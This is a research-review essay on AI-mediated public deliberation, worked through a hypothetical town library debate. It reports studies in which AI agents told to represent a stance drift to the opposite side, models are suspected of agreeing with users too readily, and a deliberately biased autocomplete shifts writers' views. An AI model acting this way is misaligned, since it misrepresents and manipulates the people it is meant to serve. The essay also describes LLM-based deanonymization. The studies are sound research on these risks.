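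*Beyond argumentation* describes two further experiments, with 5,000 participants, on deliberation.io, a research platform for deliberation. An AI held a Socratic dialogue with people, prompting them to set out the arguments for their own position. In the first experiment, on gun regulation based on mental health, people with extreme views who had this dialogue became more moderate than those who reflected in writing, used an AI that helped them manage their emotions, or used one that corrected their grammar.

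The second experiment compared the Socratic dialogue with grammar correction, on abortion, handguns and voter ID. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also endorsed fewer extreme comments and gave more money across party lines. Because donations cost money, they are harder to dismiss as outward agreement than ratings are.

Only some of the effects lasted a month. The people whose views changed most had been less confident at the start, were more easily swayed by political leaders and had little contact with the other party. The transcripts suggest that their views changed because they considered other perspectives, not because their arguments improved. A Socratic dialogue might therefore help a townsperson who has never thought much about the library, but do less for someone who has been writing to the local paper about it for years.

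### Using deliberative polls to judge an AI's influence

An organiser who lets people talk to an AI before a meeting needs a way to tell whether its influence on them is acceptable. Judging this by the direction of the influence is difficult because people disagree about which way opinion ought to move. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose checking whether the influence resembles that of a process people already regard as fair, and they chose the deliberative poll for the comparison.

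Their method has four steps:

1. They took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The subjects were taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting reform and the behaviour of chatbots.
2. For each proposal, they calculated how far the average opinion of the poll's participants had moved.
3. They asked 4,088 other Americans to rate the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, and to discuss the topic with one of six models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The models had no instruction to persuade. A quarter of the participants talked to the model about travel instead. Everyone then rated the proposals again.
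4. They checked whether the proposals that gained or lost support in the polls also did so after the conversations with AI.

The two sets of changes were positively related for both the political questions and the questions about chatbots. They showed no sign of a relationship among people who had talked about travel, so the content of the conversation seems to have mattered. About 44 percent of the people who had discussed a policy thought the conversation had changed their views. The six models had very similar effects, which is reassuring about any one of them, but they could all push opinion the same way.

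Unlike the original polls, the AI conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. The standard deviation of opinions fell by about 0.13 points in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations, although the rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and did not narrow after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models agreed with people too readily, but they did not test this. A wider spread is not necessarily a fault, but a chatbot may not make people listen to opponents, as a deliberative poll does.

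One weakness of the benchmark is that it compares averages, which can match even if different people moved, or the same people moved for different reasons. Suppose a deliberative poll on the library raised average support by one point because people learned who uses the computers. If an AI raised it by one point with invented figures on book loans, the AI would score just as well. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar changes can come from very different processes.

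The polls are also an imperfect standard. Experts choose what goes into the briefing material, and nobody can do that neutrally. Some of the change in a poll may come from answering the same questions twice. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because too much had changed since the last poll.

It is also unclear what to conclude when an AI and a poll disagree, because the AI might have given people better information than the poll did. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one by one and advise against training models to score well on the benchmark. But to investigate, an organiser would have to read the conversations, and a resident may have been frank with the chatbot because she thought nobody would read them.

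## Does AI mediation make people's views too much alike?

Hewitt and colleagues found that conversations with six different AI models affected Americans' opinions in very similar ways. If towns all over the country discussed their libraries through one AI mediator, and it leaned slightly towards closure, every town would feel the same push. Critics call effects like this homogenization, but they use the word for three separate changes:

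- **Blander text.** Opinions read alike because one model words them all. The resident's complaint about the heating bill and her neighbour's point about the computers both end up as a sentence on "balancing cost and access".
- **Less spread within a group.** Members' views are closer together after the discussion than before, which is what Luskin and colleagues' measure H records.
- **The same shift in many groups.** Groups that never meet move in the same direction because one model mediates for all of them.

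Each can happen without the others. For example, if every member of every group moved one point towards closure, national opinion would shift considerably, but the spread within each group would stay the same and H would be zero.

### One slant in every group

Human mediators have slants too. A mediator who considers libraries a luxury may, without meaning to, summarise the case for closing one a little more persuasively. But she can only work with a few groups, and the mediator in the next town may lean the other way, whereas a model's slant reaches every group that uses it.

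Suppose 100 towns discuss their libraries, and each mediator's slant moves the town's average rating up or down on the 0 to 10 scale. Across all the mediators a town might choose, the slants average zero and have a standard deviation, σ, of 0.5 points. If each town chooses its own mediator independently, the standard deviation of the average slant over n towns is:

σ / √n = 0.5 / √100 = 0.05

The slants of independent mediators nearly cancel out in the average, and the standard deviation of that average falls to 0.005 with 10,000 towns. If all the towns use one model, they share the same slant, and the standard deviation stays at 0.5 however many towns there are.

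*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising this concern in 2021 for algorithms that classify cases. When many institutions use the same model, their errors become perfectly correlated, and they lose the benefit of having many decision-makers.

Towns could use different models, but that helps only if the models have different slants. If ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between any two mediators' slants, the standard deviation of the average becomes:

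σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

This gives the figure for independent mediators when ρ is 0 and the figure for a single model when ρ is 1. If ρ were only 0.2, it would give 0.23 for 100 towns, so averaging would still leave nearly half of the typical slant. Human mediators' slants presumably correlate a little too, especially if one organisation trains them all.

Nobody has measured ρ for AI mediators, but a study of AI writing assistance suggests that it is well above zero. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. All three changed readers' impressions of the writer in the same direction on 18 of 20 rating scales, and no two models produced significant changes in opposite directions on any scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that much research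 assumes that using different models brings benefits.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) defends using a single system, arguing that one "ensemble" can combine many algorithms and do at least as well as the same algorithms used separately. An AI mediator built this way would take drafts from several models for every group. That would reduce the slants that differ between models but leave any slant they share. But researchers can test a single system on thousands of discussions and correct it once, which nobody could do for 100 human mediators.

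The clearest sign of a common shift in real groups comes from the experiment by Parisi and colleagues, where the problem-spotting AI led groups to give less money to one charity. A measure of spread within groups would have missed this. However, the researchers compared individual charities only in an exploratory analysis, and with nine charities, a gap in at least one is more likely to appear by chance.

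### Majorities and minorities in the Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues also examined whose views shifted when the Habermas Machine reduced division within groups. Members started on different sides in about 77 percent of the 1,047 rounds in the study's main cohorts. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent.

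The majority's advantage is larger than it looks. If people in a group split four to one changed sides at random, the minority would usually grow, because four people could leave the majority and only one could leave the minority. Minorities tended to shrink instead, so something was pulling people towards the majority.

The statements moved the other way. To measure whose opinions they reflected, the researchers used a language model that turns a text into 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then found the line that runs from "disagree" to "agree" on each question and measured where each text fell on it. They treated a group statement's position as a mixture of the average positions of the two sides:

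statement = w × minority + (1 − w) × majority

Suppose the minority's opinions fall at 0 on the line and the majority's at 10. Tessler and colleagues found that the first statements gave the minority a weight, w, of 0.29, which would put a statement at 7.1. That weight equals the minority's average share of members, 29 percent. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, which would put the statement at 6.4. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision takes in its objections.

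This is good evidence that the machine does not just write down what most people think. But the line shows only which side a text leans towards, and the opinions' positions on it account for about 41 percent of the variation in people's own ratings. It does not show whose reasons the statement contains. A statement recommending that the library open three days a week would fall near the middle whether or not it mentioned the people who apply for benefits there.

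The weighting also depends on how the machine counts predicted preferences. Tessler and colleagues (2026) say an organiser could change the voting rule to give the minority more weight. Researchers tested a predecessor of the machine with rules ranging from equal weight for everybody to one that considered only the most dissenting member.

### Five questions on which groups moved together

In the virtual citizens' assembly, every group discussed the same nine questions, so Tessler and colleagues could check whether the groups moved the same way. They found some evidence of this on five:

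| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for prisons and asylum and more marginal for the other three. Opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 percent, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

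Habermas would expect separate groups to reach similar views if the better argument wins in each. A slant in the model would produce the same pattern. Most of the five shifts were toward views British people would call left-wing, but the one on national pride was not, which is weak evidence against a simple political slant.

The researchers tested for bias in two ways. For each group, they calculated the share of statements that fell on the majority's side of the group's median opinion. They found no link between this share and how far the group moved towards the majority. For the assembly, they calculated the share of statements on the "agree" side and found no significant link between what a group read and how many of its members came to agree.

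These results make it unlikely that people just followed whichever way their group's drafts leaned. But they do not support the claim in the paper's summary that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". Both tests compare groups with one another, so they can detect a slant only if it is stronger in some groups than in others. If the drafts leaned equally far towards lighter sentencing in every group, as one might fear when a single model writes them all, the tests would find nothing, however much the slant had changed people's minds.

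The tests could also have missed a moderate effect. The estimated slope for the assembly was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so values from just below zero to about 0.25 are compatible with the data. Errors in placing texts on the line would tend to make any real link look weaker. A draft can also influence people through the arguments it includes, even if it falls at the median.

All five shifts were towards agreeing with the position as the survey worded it. Some people may have become more inclined to agree, as sometimes happens when a survey repeats its questions, and the assembly had no control group to rule this out. A better design would give the same nine questions to some groups with the machine, some with a different model and some with human mediators, and reverse the wording for half the participants. If views shifted only in the groups with the machine, the machine would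 be the likely cause.

### Minority views in AI summaries

Research on AI summaries, writing help and AI agents is more worrying than the Habermas Machine data, but none of it involved people deliberating with one another.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarise public input. For its study of minority views, 1,000 Americans wrote opinions on tariff policy and another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. They worked alone and said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Each model summarised the opinions, and a separate model trained on human ratings scored how well the summary captured each person's view, from 0 to 1.

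All 18 models captured the views of self-described minorities less well than other people's. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, while the best and worst models differed by about 0.07 in overall summarising score. The researchers also used software to identify minorities by finding opinions whose content was unusual for their side or topic, and found average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. The gap almost disappeared when they picked people at random instead, so it did not come merely from comparing a small group with a large one.

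The two methods found largely different people. Those who described themselves as a minority often sounded unsure, though their opinions were fairly common. The software found people with rare reasons, such as someone who welcomed tariffs because they might restart conversations about race. The resident's neighbour is like the people the software found. Plenty of people want to keep the library, but few would mention applying for benefits there, as he does, and his reason is the one that could change her mind.

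The scoring model agreed only moderately with human judges (a correlation of about 0.48), and a summary can score lower without leaving a view out entirely. Some loss may also be unavoidable, because a short summary that gives each opinion space in proportion to its support has little room for an opinion held by one person in 50. A council looking for reasons it hadn't thought of would want a different summary from a council that wants to know how opinion is divided.

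### Writing help that makes people sound alike

Many people already use AI to write down their views, so an AI mediator may receive opinions that another model has polished. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, 1,501 British adults each wrote about three political propositions. An AI then drafted another version, which they edited until it reflected their opinion. More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had drafted.

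The AI versions made writers seem more alike. Readers' ratings varied significantly less on 22 of 29 measures, including how confident the writer seemed. Writers also seemed more optimistic and less angry, but 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident, and very slightly less open to changing their minds. An AI that made the resident's hesitant case for closure sound confident would leave her with more to retract if she changed her mind.

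The writers disliked the idea of AI making their politics look more extreme, but they edited the AI's drafts only 23 percent of the time and preferred them to their own paragraphs in 63 percent of cases. Neither warning them about the distortions nor instructing the AI to preserve their stance made a reliable difference. Using another model to choose among drafts reduced the distortion, but writers liked the results less. An organiser therefore can't rely on participants to correct a draft just because they are free to.

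Models also often fail to preserve mild opinions when no person is involved. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, had a model write an argument from one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and then had the same model identify the stance from the text. Across 112 debate topics, none of nine models recovered the original stance more than 70 percent of the time at its default settings. GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" almost always but "agree" only about 15 percent of the time. Mild stances often came back as strong ones. Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work and reason for longer raised its overall rate from 59 to about 78 percent.

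Most people who move towards the other side in a discussion probably move only a little, and a system that confuses "agree" with "agree strongly" will record these small moves inaccurately. An AI that summarises a summary risks repeating the error at each step.

Writing with AI can also change the writer's own opinions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments by Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his team, with over 2,500 participants. People wrote short essays on subjects such as the death penalty, some using an auto-complete tool that the researchers had deliberately biased. Those who saw its suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, including people who had accepted none of them, and a disclaimer did not prevent the shift. About three-quarters of those with AI help thought the suggestions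 were "reasonable and balanced".

The experiments show what a slanted assistant can do, but not how slanted ordinary assistants are. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that the effect occurs because people who write with an opinionated assistant stop searching their own memory for ideas and start evaluating the ones on the screen. Naaman himself writes down his thoughts before turning to AI, and the Habermas Machine's participants likewise write their opinions before they see a draft. Their critiques, however, respond to the ideas in the draft.

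### AI agents that drift together

*Habermolt* proposes a system in which AI representatives deliberate for people. Such a system would depend on the representatives keeping the views they were given. Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026) tested this in *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* by instructing pairs of AI agents to hold the same strong opinion. The two agents exchanged 20 messages on one of eight American political issues, such as healthcare or gun control. Neither had heard an opposing argument, so any change of side had to come from the model. The researchers ran 50 conversations for each combination of issue, side and model, using nine models, most of them from 2024 or earlier.

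Agents instructed to be conservative often ended up making liberal arguments, and the reverse was much rarer. In one test on climate change, 92 percent of conservative pairs drifted towards the liberal side and no liberal pair drifted the other way. Groups of five and ten agents drifted about as often as pairs. When the researchers gave the agents a questionnaire, most answered in line with their instructions, so a standard check before the discussion would have found few problems.

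The size of the effect is uncertain. Another language model judged each message's stance, and the researchers rewrote the agent's instructions to match, so one misreading could have made the agent actually switch sides. They also counted the largest deviation in each conversation, which gives weight to a single odd message. When a different model judged the climate conversations, it found drift in 30 percent of the liberal pairs, where the first model had found none. It still found drift in 93 percent of the conservative pairs, so the imbalance seems real.

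No people took part, and this kind of drift might not influence human listeners. But if a resident with conservative views sent an AI representative, it could give up her position even though no one had argued against it. She would then be wrongly recorded as having changed her mind.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, mixed people with AI agents in a game where nobody had an opinion to defend. Over 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape and saw each other's descriptions, and the group gradually settled on a shared description. When one participant in eight was an AI, the agents adapted to the people. Agreement was weaker in groups that were a third or half AI. When three-quarters were AI, agreement was strong again, but the people had adopted the agents' way of describing things.

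About 80 percent of descriptions in the human-led groups compared the shape to something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit, but only 5 percent did in the groups that were mostly AI, where people talked about triangles and squares. The two kinds of group would have looked much the same on measures of agreement alone. The agents had an advantage because they ran on the same model. Their first descriptions were already similar, and they changed them less than people did. People at first resisted descriptions they thought came from an AI, then gradually gave in as these came to look like the group's norm. A game about shapes is weak evidence of how people would defend a library, but it suggests that several agents built on one model can act like an organised majority.

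### Agreement that comes from shared facts

People's views can also become more alike because they have learned the same thing. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, studied this with 138 groups of three, who had to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Everyone saw four facts about each candidate, and each member also had two that the others couldn't see. Each person's information favored a different candidate, so the group could find the right one only by pooling their information.

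Some groups had an AI that wrote to everyone, some had one that messaged each member privately, and others had none. The AI summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It had no facts about the candidates. Of the 46 groups without an AI, 15 unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 in each AI condition.

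Groups with a shared AI revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. A measure of homogenization would show that views converged more in the groups with the AI, and they were right to converge. In the library debate, the neighbour knows something the others don't, and an AI that got him to share it might bring the town's views closer together for a good reason.

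The experiment may somewhat overstate the AI's benefit. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and members earned a bonus when they did. Groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement could come from a third member joining two who were already right. The task also had a correct answer, whereas people who know all the facts about the library can still disagree about what it is worth. An AI that treated their disagreement as a lack of information would be pushing them to agree.

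Groups can also agree on what they dispute by endorsing a statement that describes their differences. Tessler and colleagues call this "settled disagreement". The organiser can recognise it when endorsement of the statement is high but people's ratings of the question itself are as far apart as before.

### Keeping disagreement in the result

Pol.is preserves disagreement by drawing a map of it. Another method is to publish several statements instead of one, and to guarantee that sizeable groups get one they can accept. Sara Fish and colleagues proposed this in *Generative Social Choice* (2023). Suppose 100 townspeople give their views on the library and the organiser wants a slate of five statements. Each statement should speak for 20 people, and the ideal procedure works as follows:

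1. Find the statement that some group of 20 people would endorse most strongly, judging each possible group by its least enthusiastic member.
2. Add it to the slate and assign it to those 20 people.
3. Repeat with the people who remain until the slate has five statements.

In practice, language models write the candidate statements and predict how strongly each person would endorse them.

The slate then satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. Suppose 20 residents would all give 8 out of 10 or higher to a statement in favour of closing the library and spending the money on buses, but the slate leaves that statement out. At least one of them must then be assigned a statement that she rates at 8 or higher. The same holds for any 20 people, any missing statement and any rating. The condition does not promise this to each of the 20, and it guarantees nothing to a group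 of 15 unless the organiser allows more statements.

Matching each person with one statement also discourages vagueness. Fish and colleagues considered letting people divide their claim to representation among several statements, and concluded that this would produce slates of "vague, inoffensive statements". The method is better suited to a whole town than to a group of five, where it can do little because five statements would just be five people's opinions.

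A slate can still mislead if it gives unequal camps equal room. The 2025 sequel to *Generative Social Choice* describes a slate with one statement for an opinion and one against it, which would suggest an even split even if very few people were on one side. Its stricter rule gives each opinion space in proportion to the number of people who hold it, so an opinion shared by nine-tenths of participants gets nine-tenths of the length. By that standard, the Habermas Machine's first statements gave minorities the right weight, and its revised ones gave them slightly more than that. An organiser who wants to keep rare reasons might prefer the revised ones.

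Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, go further and treat a failure to agree as a finding. Their system, designed around needs expressed by United Nations stakeholders, takes a policy question and creates AI personas with different backgrounds and ethical outlooks. The personas debate under formal rules. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and it stands if nobody answers it. A proposal counts as agreed only if it survives the arguments against it. Otherwise the system reports who disagrees and why, and assesses each position by that position's own values as well as by measures such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

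For a council, a report like this could be more useful than a smooth statement, because it shows who would lose from each choice and what they would lose. But no resident has taken part, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the results are no substitute for consulting the population and carry the biases of the underlying models. If the personas drift as Coppolillo and colleagues' agents did, the system will report less disagreement than the town has. The results also depend on which personas are included at the start, since later stages cannot recover a missing voice. A model asked to invent people affected by a library's closure would probably include a pensioner, a parent and a taxpayer, but might leave out a man who applies for benefits there and has never told anyone.

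## How can a platform let people revise their views without losing face?

A council that wants to hear from the man who applies for benefits at the library has to invite him and make it bearable for him to speak. Suppose it draws twelve local people by lottery to advise it on closing the library, and both he and the resident are among them. They discuss the closure online, by text, on two evenings a week apart. The council pays an outside organisation to run the process, because people may not be frank on a platform that belongs to the council while it is trying to save money.

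The organiser's design has eight steps, and nobody has tested them together. The evidence for a step is direct if researchers measured its intended effect, and inferred if the step only follows from findings about something else.

### Before the first evening

The organiser first asks each resident privately for their reasons, including the best argument for the side they lean against, and nobody takes a public position. The organiser also asks for a starting rating, from 0 (close the library) to 10 (keep it open), among a dozen questions about council spending so that it feels less like choosing a side.

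Direct evidence supports not asking for an opening position, since the Geneva students who took none changed their opinions most. They also seem to have shifted along with their groups, which is why the residents write down their reasons first. The evidence for that step is indirect and comes from the better discussions that followed AI-guided reflection. Writing also commits people a little. Deutsch and Gerard's students stuck to answers they had written on unsigned sheets, and a resident who has typed a paragraph about heating bills may do the same. Asking her for the other side's best argument might loosen the commitment, but no one has tested this.

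A platform can show a resident in the chat as Participant 7 while the organiser knows who all twelve participants are. In an early experiment, Jessup, Connolly and Galegher found that anonymous group members made more comments than named ones, were more critical and probing, and built more on other people's ideas (*The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task*). Postmes and Lea later combined nine experiments with 264 groups and again found that anonymous groups made more critical remarks, but their decisions were no better. These studies are direct evidence that people speak more freely without their names, but it is an inference that they also change their minds more freely.

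Pseudonyms offer limited protection in small groups, because members can often guess who wrote what. Hayne, Pollard and Rice (2003), in *Identification of Comment Authorship in Anonymous Group Support Systems*, had 32 groups of three to five people brainstorm anonymously, then asked the members who had written each comment. They guessed right 60 percent of the time, against 35 percent by chance. Jokes gave people away most often. Guesses were less accurate in larger groups. Hayne and Rice (1997), in *Attribution accuracy when using anonymity in group support systems*, studied seven work groups of 13 to 26 people who had worked together for years. Their guesses were right about 12 percent of the time, roughly twice the chance rate.

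The twelve residents probably fall somewhere in between. The researchers asked people to guess, which exaggerates the problem if nobody would otherwise try. But in earlier meetings, they had seen participants use the breaks to try to work out who had said what. Wrong guesses can also make the wrong person lose face. If the group mistakes Participant 7 for the retired accountant, he loses face for a retraction someone else made.

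The organiser could have an AI reword every comment in the same plain style. That would hide the cues in people's writing, but it can also make a hesitant writer sound sure of herself. A simpler precaution is to keep the transcript off the internet. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that matches pseudonymous writers to their other accounts by what they write. In its best result, the system found 68 percent of the true matches, and nine out of ten of the matches it made were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. A neighbour could one day use a similar system to match people in a published chat to accounts in the town's Facebook group.

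Anonymity also makes it easier to insult others or make things up. Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues (2021), in *Demographics and (Equal?) Voice*, note that it can "cut both ways" for this reason. The main safeguard is the organiser's list of names, which lets the organiser give each resident one account, remove someone who is abusive, and find out whether Participant 3 owns the building next door and wants to buy the site. The list can't show whether someone has made up a story about a sick mother. Because the organiser holds twelve people's names next to their private opinions, the residents also have to trust the organiser more than they trust each other.

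### While the twelve discuss

The platform labels every rating "provisional" and asks for a new one after the briefing, after the first evening and before the last evening. Because everyone answers again, nobody has to take the initiative to revise a rating. This borrows from the Delphi method, in which participants are invited to revise their answers in every round.

Common Ground for Action, a platform already in use, does something similar. Kennedy and colleagues studied it in 275 sessions with more than 1,600 people. The platform asks participants whether they support each proposed action and could live with its drawbacks. It reveals the answers all at once and only as totals, and people can change their answers at any time. An action becomes common ground if at least 75 percent of participants support it and accept its drawbacks, which would be nine of our twelve residents.

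Kennedy and colleagues examined who took part and how satisfied they were. They did not compare the platform with one that shows names or prevents people from changing their answers, so the case for hidden ratings that people can change is an inference. They found no overall difference in participation between men and women, but non-white participants and the oldest participants took part less, so a text chat may not suit all twelve equally.

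Provisional answers carry a risk that Delphi experts, who never meet, don't face. If the neighbour gives up on Saturday opening because seven people seem ready to keep the computers, and two of them then back out, he has conceded something for nothing. People could also exaggerate their demands in the early rounds to leave room for bargaining.

Live updates can also reveal who has changed their mind. Common Ground for Action updates its graph in real time. If someone in a group of twelve mentions the computers, Participant 7 types "oh, I see", and support for closure then drops from seven to six, everyone can tell it was Participant 7. The organiser should therefore update the total only after all twelve have answered.

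Even then, members can use the total to narrow down who changed their mind. If one person has stopped supporting closure, a member who still supports it knows that it was one of six people, or one of three if she is sure of the other three. An average is worse, because if it rises from 4.0 to 4.5, the group can work out that its ratings went up by six points in all, and perhaps that one person has changed sides entirely. The organiser could report only whether most people lean towards closing, most lean towards keeping, or the group is split. The organiser should also show the arguments before any total, since the Delphi participants drifted towards a majority that did not exist.

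A larger drawback of showing only totals is that nobody hears why the resident changed her mind, which might have persuaded others more than anything else that evening. The platform can recover some of this by adding a box marked "something that changed my view" and showing everyone the responses with no pseudonyms attached. If the resident writes that she hadn't known where people would apply for benefits, the neighbour learns that his point persuaded someone, but not who it was.

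### The draft and the people who disagree with it

On the second evening, an AI mediator drafts a recommendation from the reasons and the chat. The draft proposes opening the library three days a week and keeping the computers. Each sentence links to the comments behind it, and anyone can object, suggest different wording or reject the whole text.

A platform can redraft a group statement in response to people's critiques and link each sentence to the opinions it came from. People in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred drafts that took in their critiques, though the experiments did not include such links. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* supports adding them. It argues that people must be able to trace, contest and reshape the way a system represents them, and that endorsement alone is a poor measure of deliberation. However, links weaken anonymity, because they lead back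 to comments that someone may recognise.

People can practically contest an AI's text outside the laboratory. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch product that transcribes small-group conversations recorded on participants' own phones and analyses them while everyone is still there, so that participants can correct its interpretation. The company reports almost 3,000 projects in two years, for clients including the cities of Amsterdam and Vienna. This shows that people will use such a tool, but not how often they overrule it.

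A mediator that is rewarded for endorsements has an incentive to write statements nobody could object to. *Habermolt*, the paper on a platform where AI representatives deliberate for their users, gives some idea of how much less actionable such statements can be. It compares ten ways of producing one statement, and two AI judges scored how actionable each result was, from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). The platform's own method, in which the representatives write statements and rank each other's, scored 2.2 and 1.5, while a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

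Specific statements may lose support, but the evidence for this is less clear. One judge thought the platform's statements fitted the representatives' views far better than the specific ones did, while the other saw little difference. All the voters and judges were AI systems, and the comparison covered ten discussions. Still, the organiser can learn from it and tell the mediator to name opening days, a budget and a review date.

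Three of the twelve still want to close the library and spend the money on buses. A Korean experiment gives a good reason not to protect them by having the AI present their argument as its own. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into groups of four, with three playing senior colleagues and one a junior. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe choice and the junior a bold one, and the junior knew that the seniors would decide on a bonus.

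Every group made one decision without AI and then another with an AI in the discussion. In half the groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments every eight messages. In the other half, it also did this, and the junior could send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as if they were its own ideas. Only the junior knew about this. The table gives the juniors' average ratings from 1 to 7.

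| | No AI | AI posts its own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI channel meant to protect the juniors made them feel less safe. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The juniors had to watch their colleagues dismiss their arguments and could not defend them without revealing who they were. Some also thought the AI had made the arguments sound too formal. About 80 percent of the groups' decisions matched what the seniors wanted. The exact figures don't mean much, because the juniors were role-playing and only twelve of them used each version of the AI, but it is believable that seniors ignored the arguments because they came from an AI.

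Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, conclude that protecting someone's identity can take away the sense that a contribution is theirs. For the library group, this suggests presenting the neighbour's point as coming from "a participant", in words he has approved. The others then know that one of them made the point, but he is probably harder to identify in a group of twelve than in a group of four. The AI can still raise its own objections, clearly labelled as the AI's, so that a lone dissenter has some support.

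The three who prefer buses write their own minority view, and the organiser sends it to the council with the main text. In *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Reboot Democracy similarly asks that any AI summary a government relies on keep disagreement visible. The support for doing this here is inferred, since no one has tested whether a written minority view makes people more honest or more willing to change their minds. It could do the opposite, because signing a dissent is a public commitment. The organiser therefore leaves the text unsigned and lets any of the three withdraw until the end.

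### The final rating and the follow-up

After the recommendation is drafted, each resident privately rates the library again from 0 to 10 and separately says whether she could live with the recommendation. The council receives both results. Suppose ten of the twelve accept three days a week, but only six rate the library above 5. The council would know it has a compromise and should not announce that the town has changed its mind.

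The rating is private to keep answers honest, and the Finnish experiment gives little reason to expect that privacy also helps people change their minds. The drawback is that the council can't ask anyone to explain a surprising number.

Six weeks later, the organiser asks for the rating again. This step has the firmest support, because most of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured after conversations with AI had faded when they contacted people again. A follow-up detects such fading but does not prevent it.

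The follow-up also requires the organiser to keep the list linking names to ratings for another six weeks, and some residents won't reply. With twelve people, two missing answers can change the result. The council may also have to set its budget before the follow-up arrives. If so, it can treat the first advice as provisional too and include a review date in its decision.

### When a change of mind has to be public

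All of this hides from the public who changed their mind and why. That is acceptable for twelve private citizens, because they speak for themselves and only give advice. But the councillors who vote on the library spend public money and ask the public for votes. Someone who voted for a councillor because she promised to save the library is entitled to know that she has dropped that promise.

| Role | While discussing | At the end |
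|---|---|---|
| Private citizen | Pseudonym, provisional ratings | The council publishes totals and reasons without names |
| Delegate of a group, such as the library's volunteers | Named, but free to float ideas without committing the group | Tells the group what she supported and why |
| Councillor | Can think aloud in a private session | Votes by name and explains any change from an earlier public position |

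The rules for councillors follow the Federal Reserve's practice before 1993 of keeping discussions private and publishing members' votes. Applying this practice to a town council is an inference, and private sessions can hide lobbying as well as honest doubt. A councillor who has to explain herself may lose less standing than she fears, since participants in Henderson and colleagues' studies thought better of politicians who admitted mistakes.

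It is harder to decide how delegates should take part. If the head of the volunteers joins the chat under her own name while everyone else has a number, her position gives her more influence and nobody can see who is disagreeing with her. If she has a number too, the volunteers can't find out whether she stood up for them. It is probably better to keep her out of the group of twelve and have her answer their questions, as experts do in a deliberative poll.

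The organiser has to be accountable too, because none of the twelve residents can check a hidden total. It could publish their final ratings from lowest to highest, without names, so that each resident can at least see whether hers is included. It should also tell people what the software does with their words. The questions for councils from a University of Cambridge dialogue on AI in local government included how residents will know that AI is in use and what data it uses.

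### Sending an AI instead

On Habermolt, the person whose view might change does not have to be in the discussion. An AI representative interviews its user and keeps notes. It then joins discussions on its own initiative, writes an opinion from the notes, proposes statements and ranks those of other representatives. A voting rule picks the winning statement. If the resident sent such a representative to the library discussion, she could not lose face, because she would not have said anything herself.

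The paper gives no evidence that anyone has revised a belief this way. By May 2026 the platform had held 140 discussions with 159 representatives and 2,404 opinions. Users can edit anything written in their name, and a weekly email shows them a recent action to check. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through a representative hosted by the platform, 8 had ever revised one.

Those eight may not have changed their minds either. The platform can't distinguish a user who means "my agent got this wrong" from one who means "I have changed my mind", and *Habermolt* suggests asking them which it is. It is also unclear how many of the other 83 read a winning statement and found it convincing but never used the edit button. The low figure is a reason for the library platform to ask all twelve for a new rating instead of waiting for them to volunteer one.

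A representative's recorded position can even change without the resident's involvement. When someone proposes a new statement, the software inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking, and the representatives can move it later. This keeps the vote up to date, but a ranking in the resident's name may include statements she has never seen. If she corrects her representative's notes, the correction affects only future discussions.

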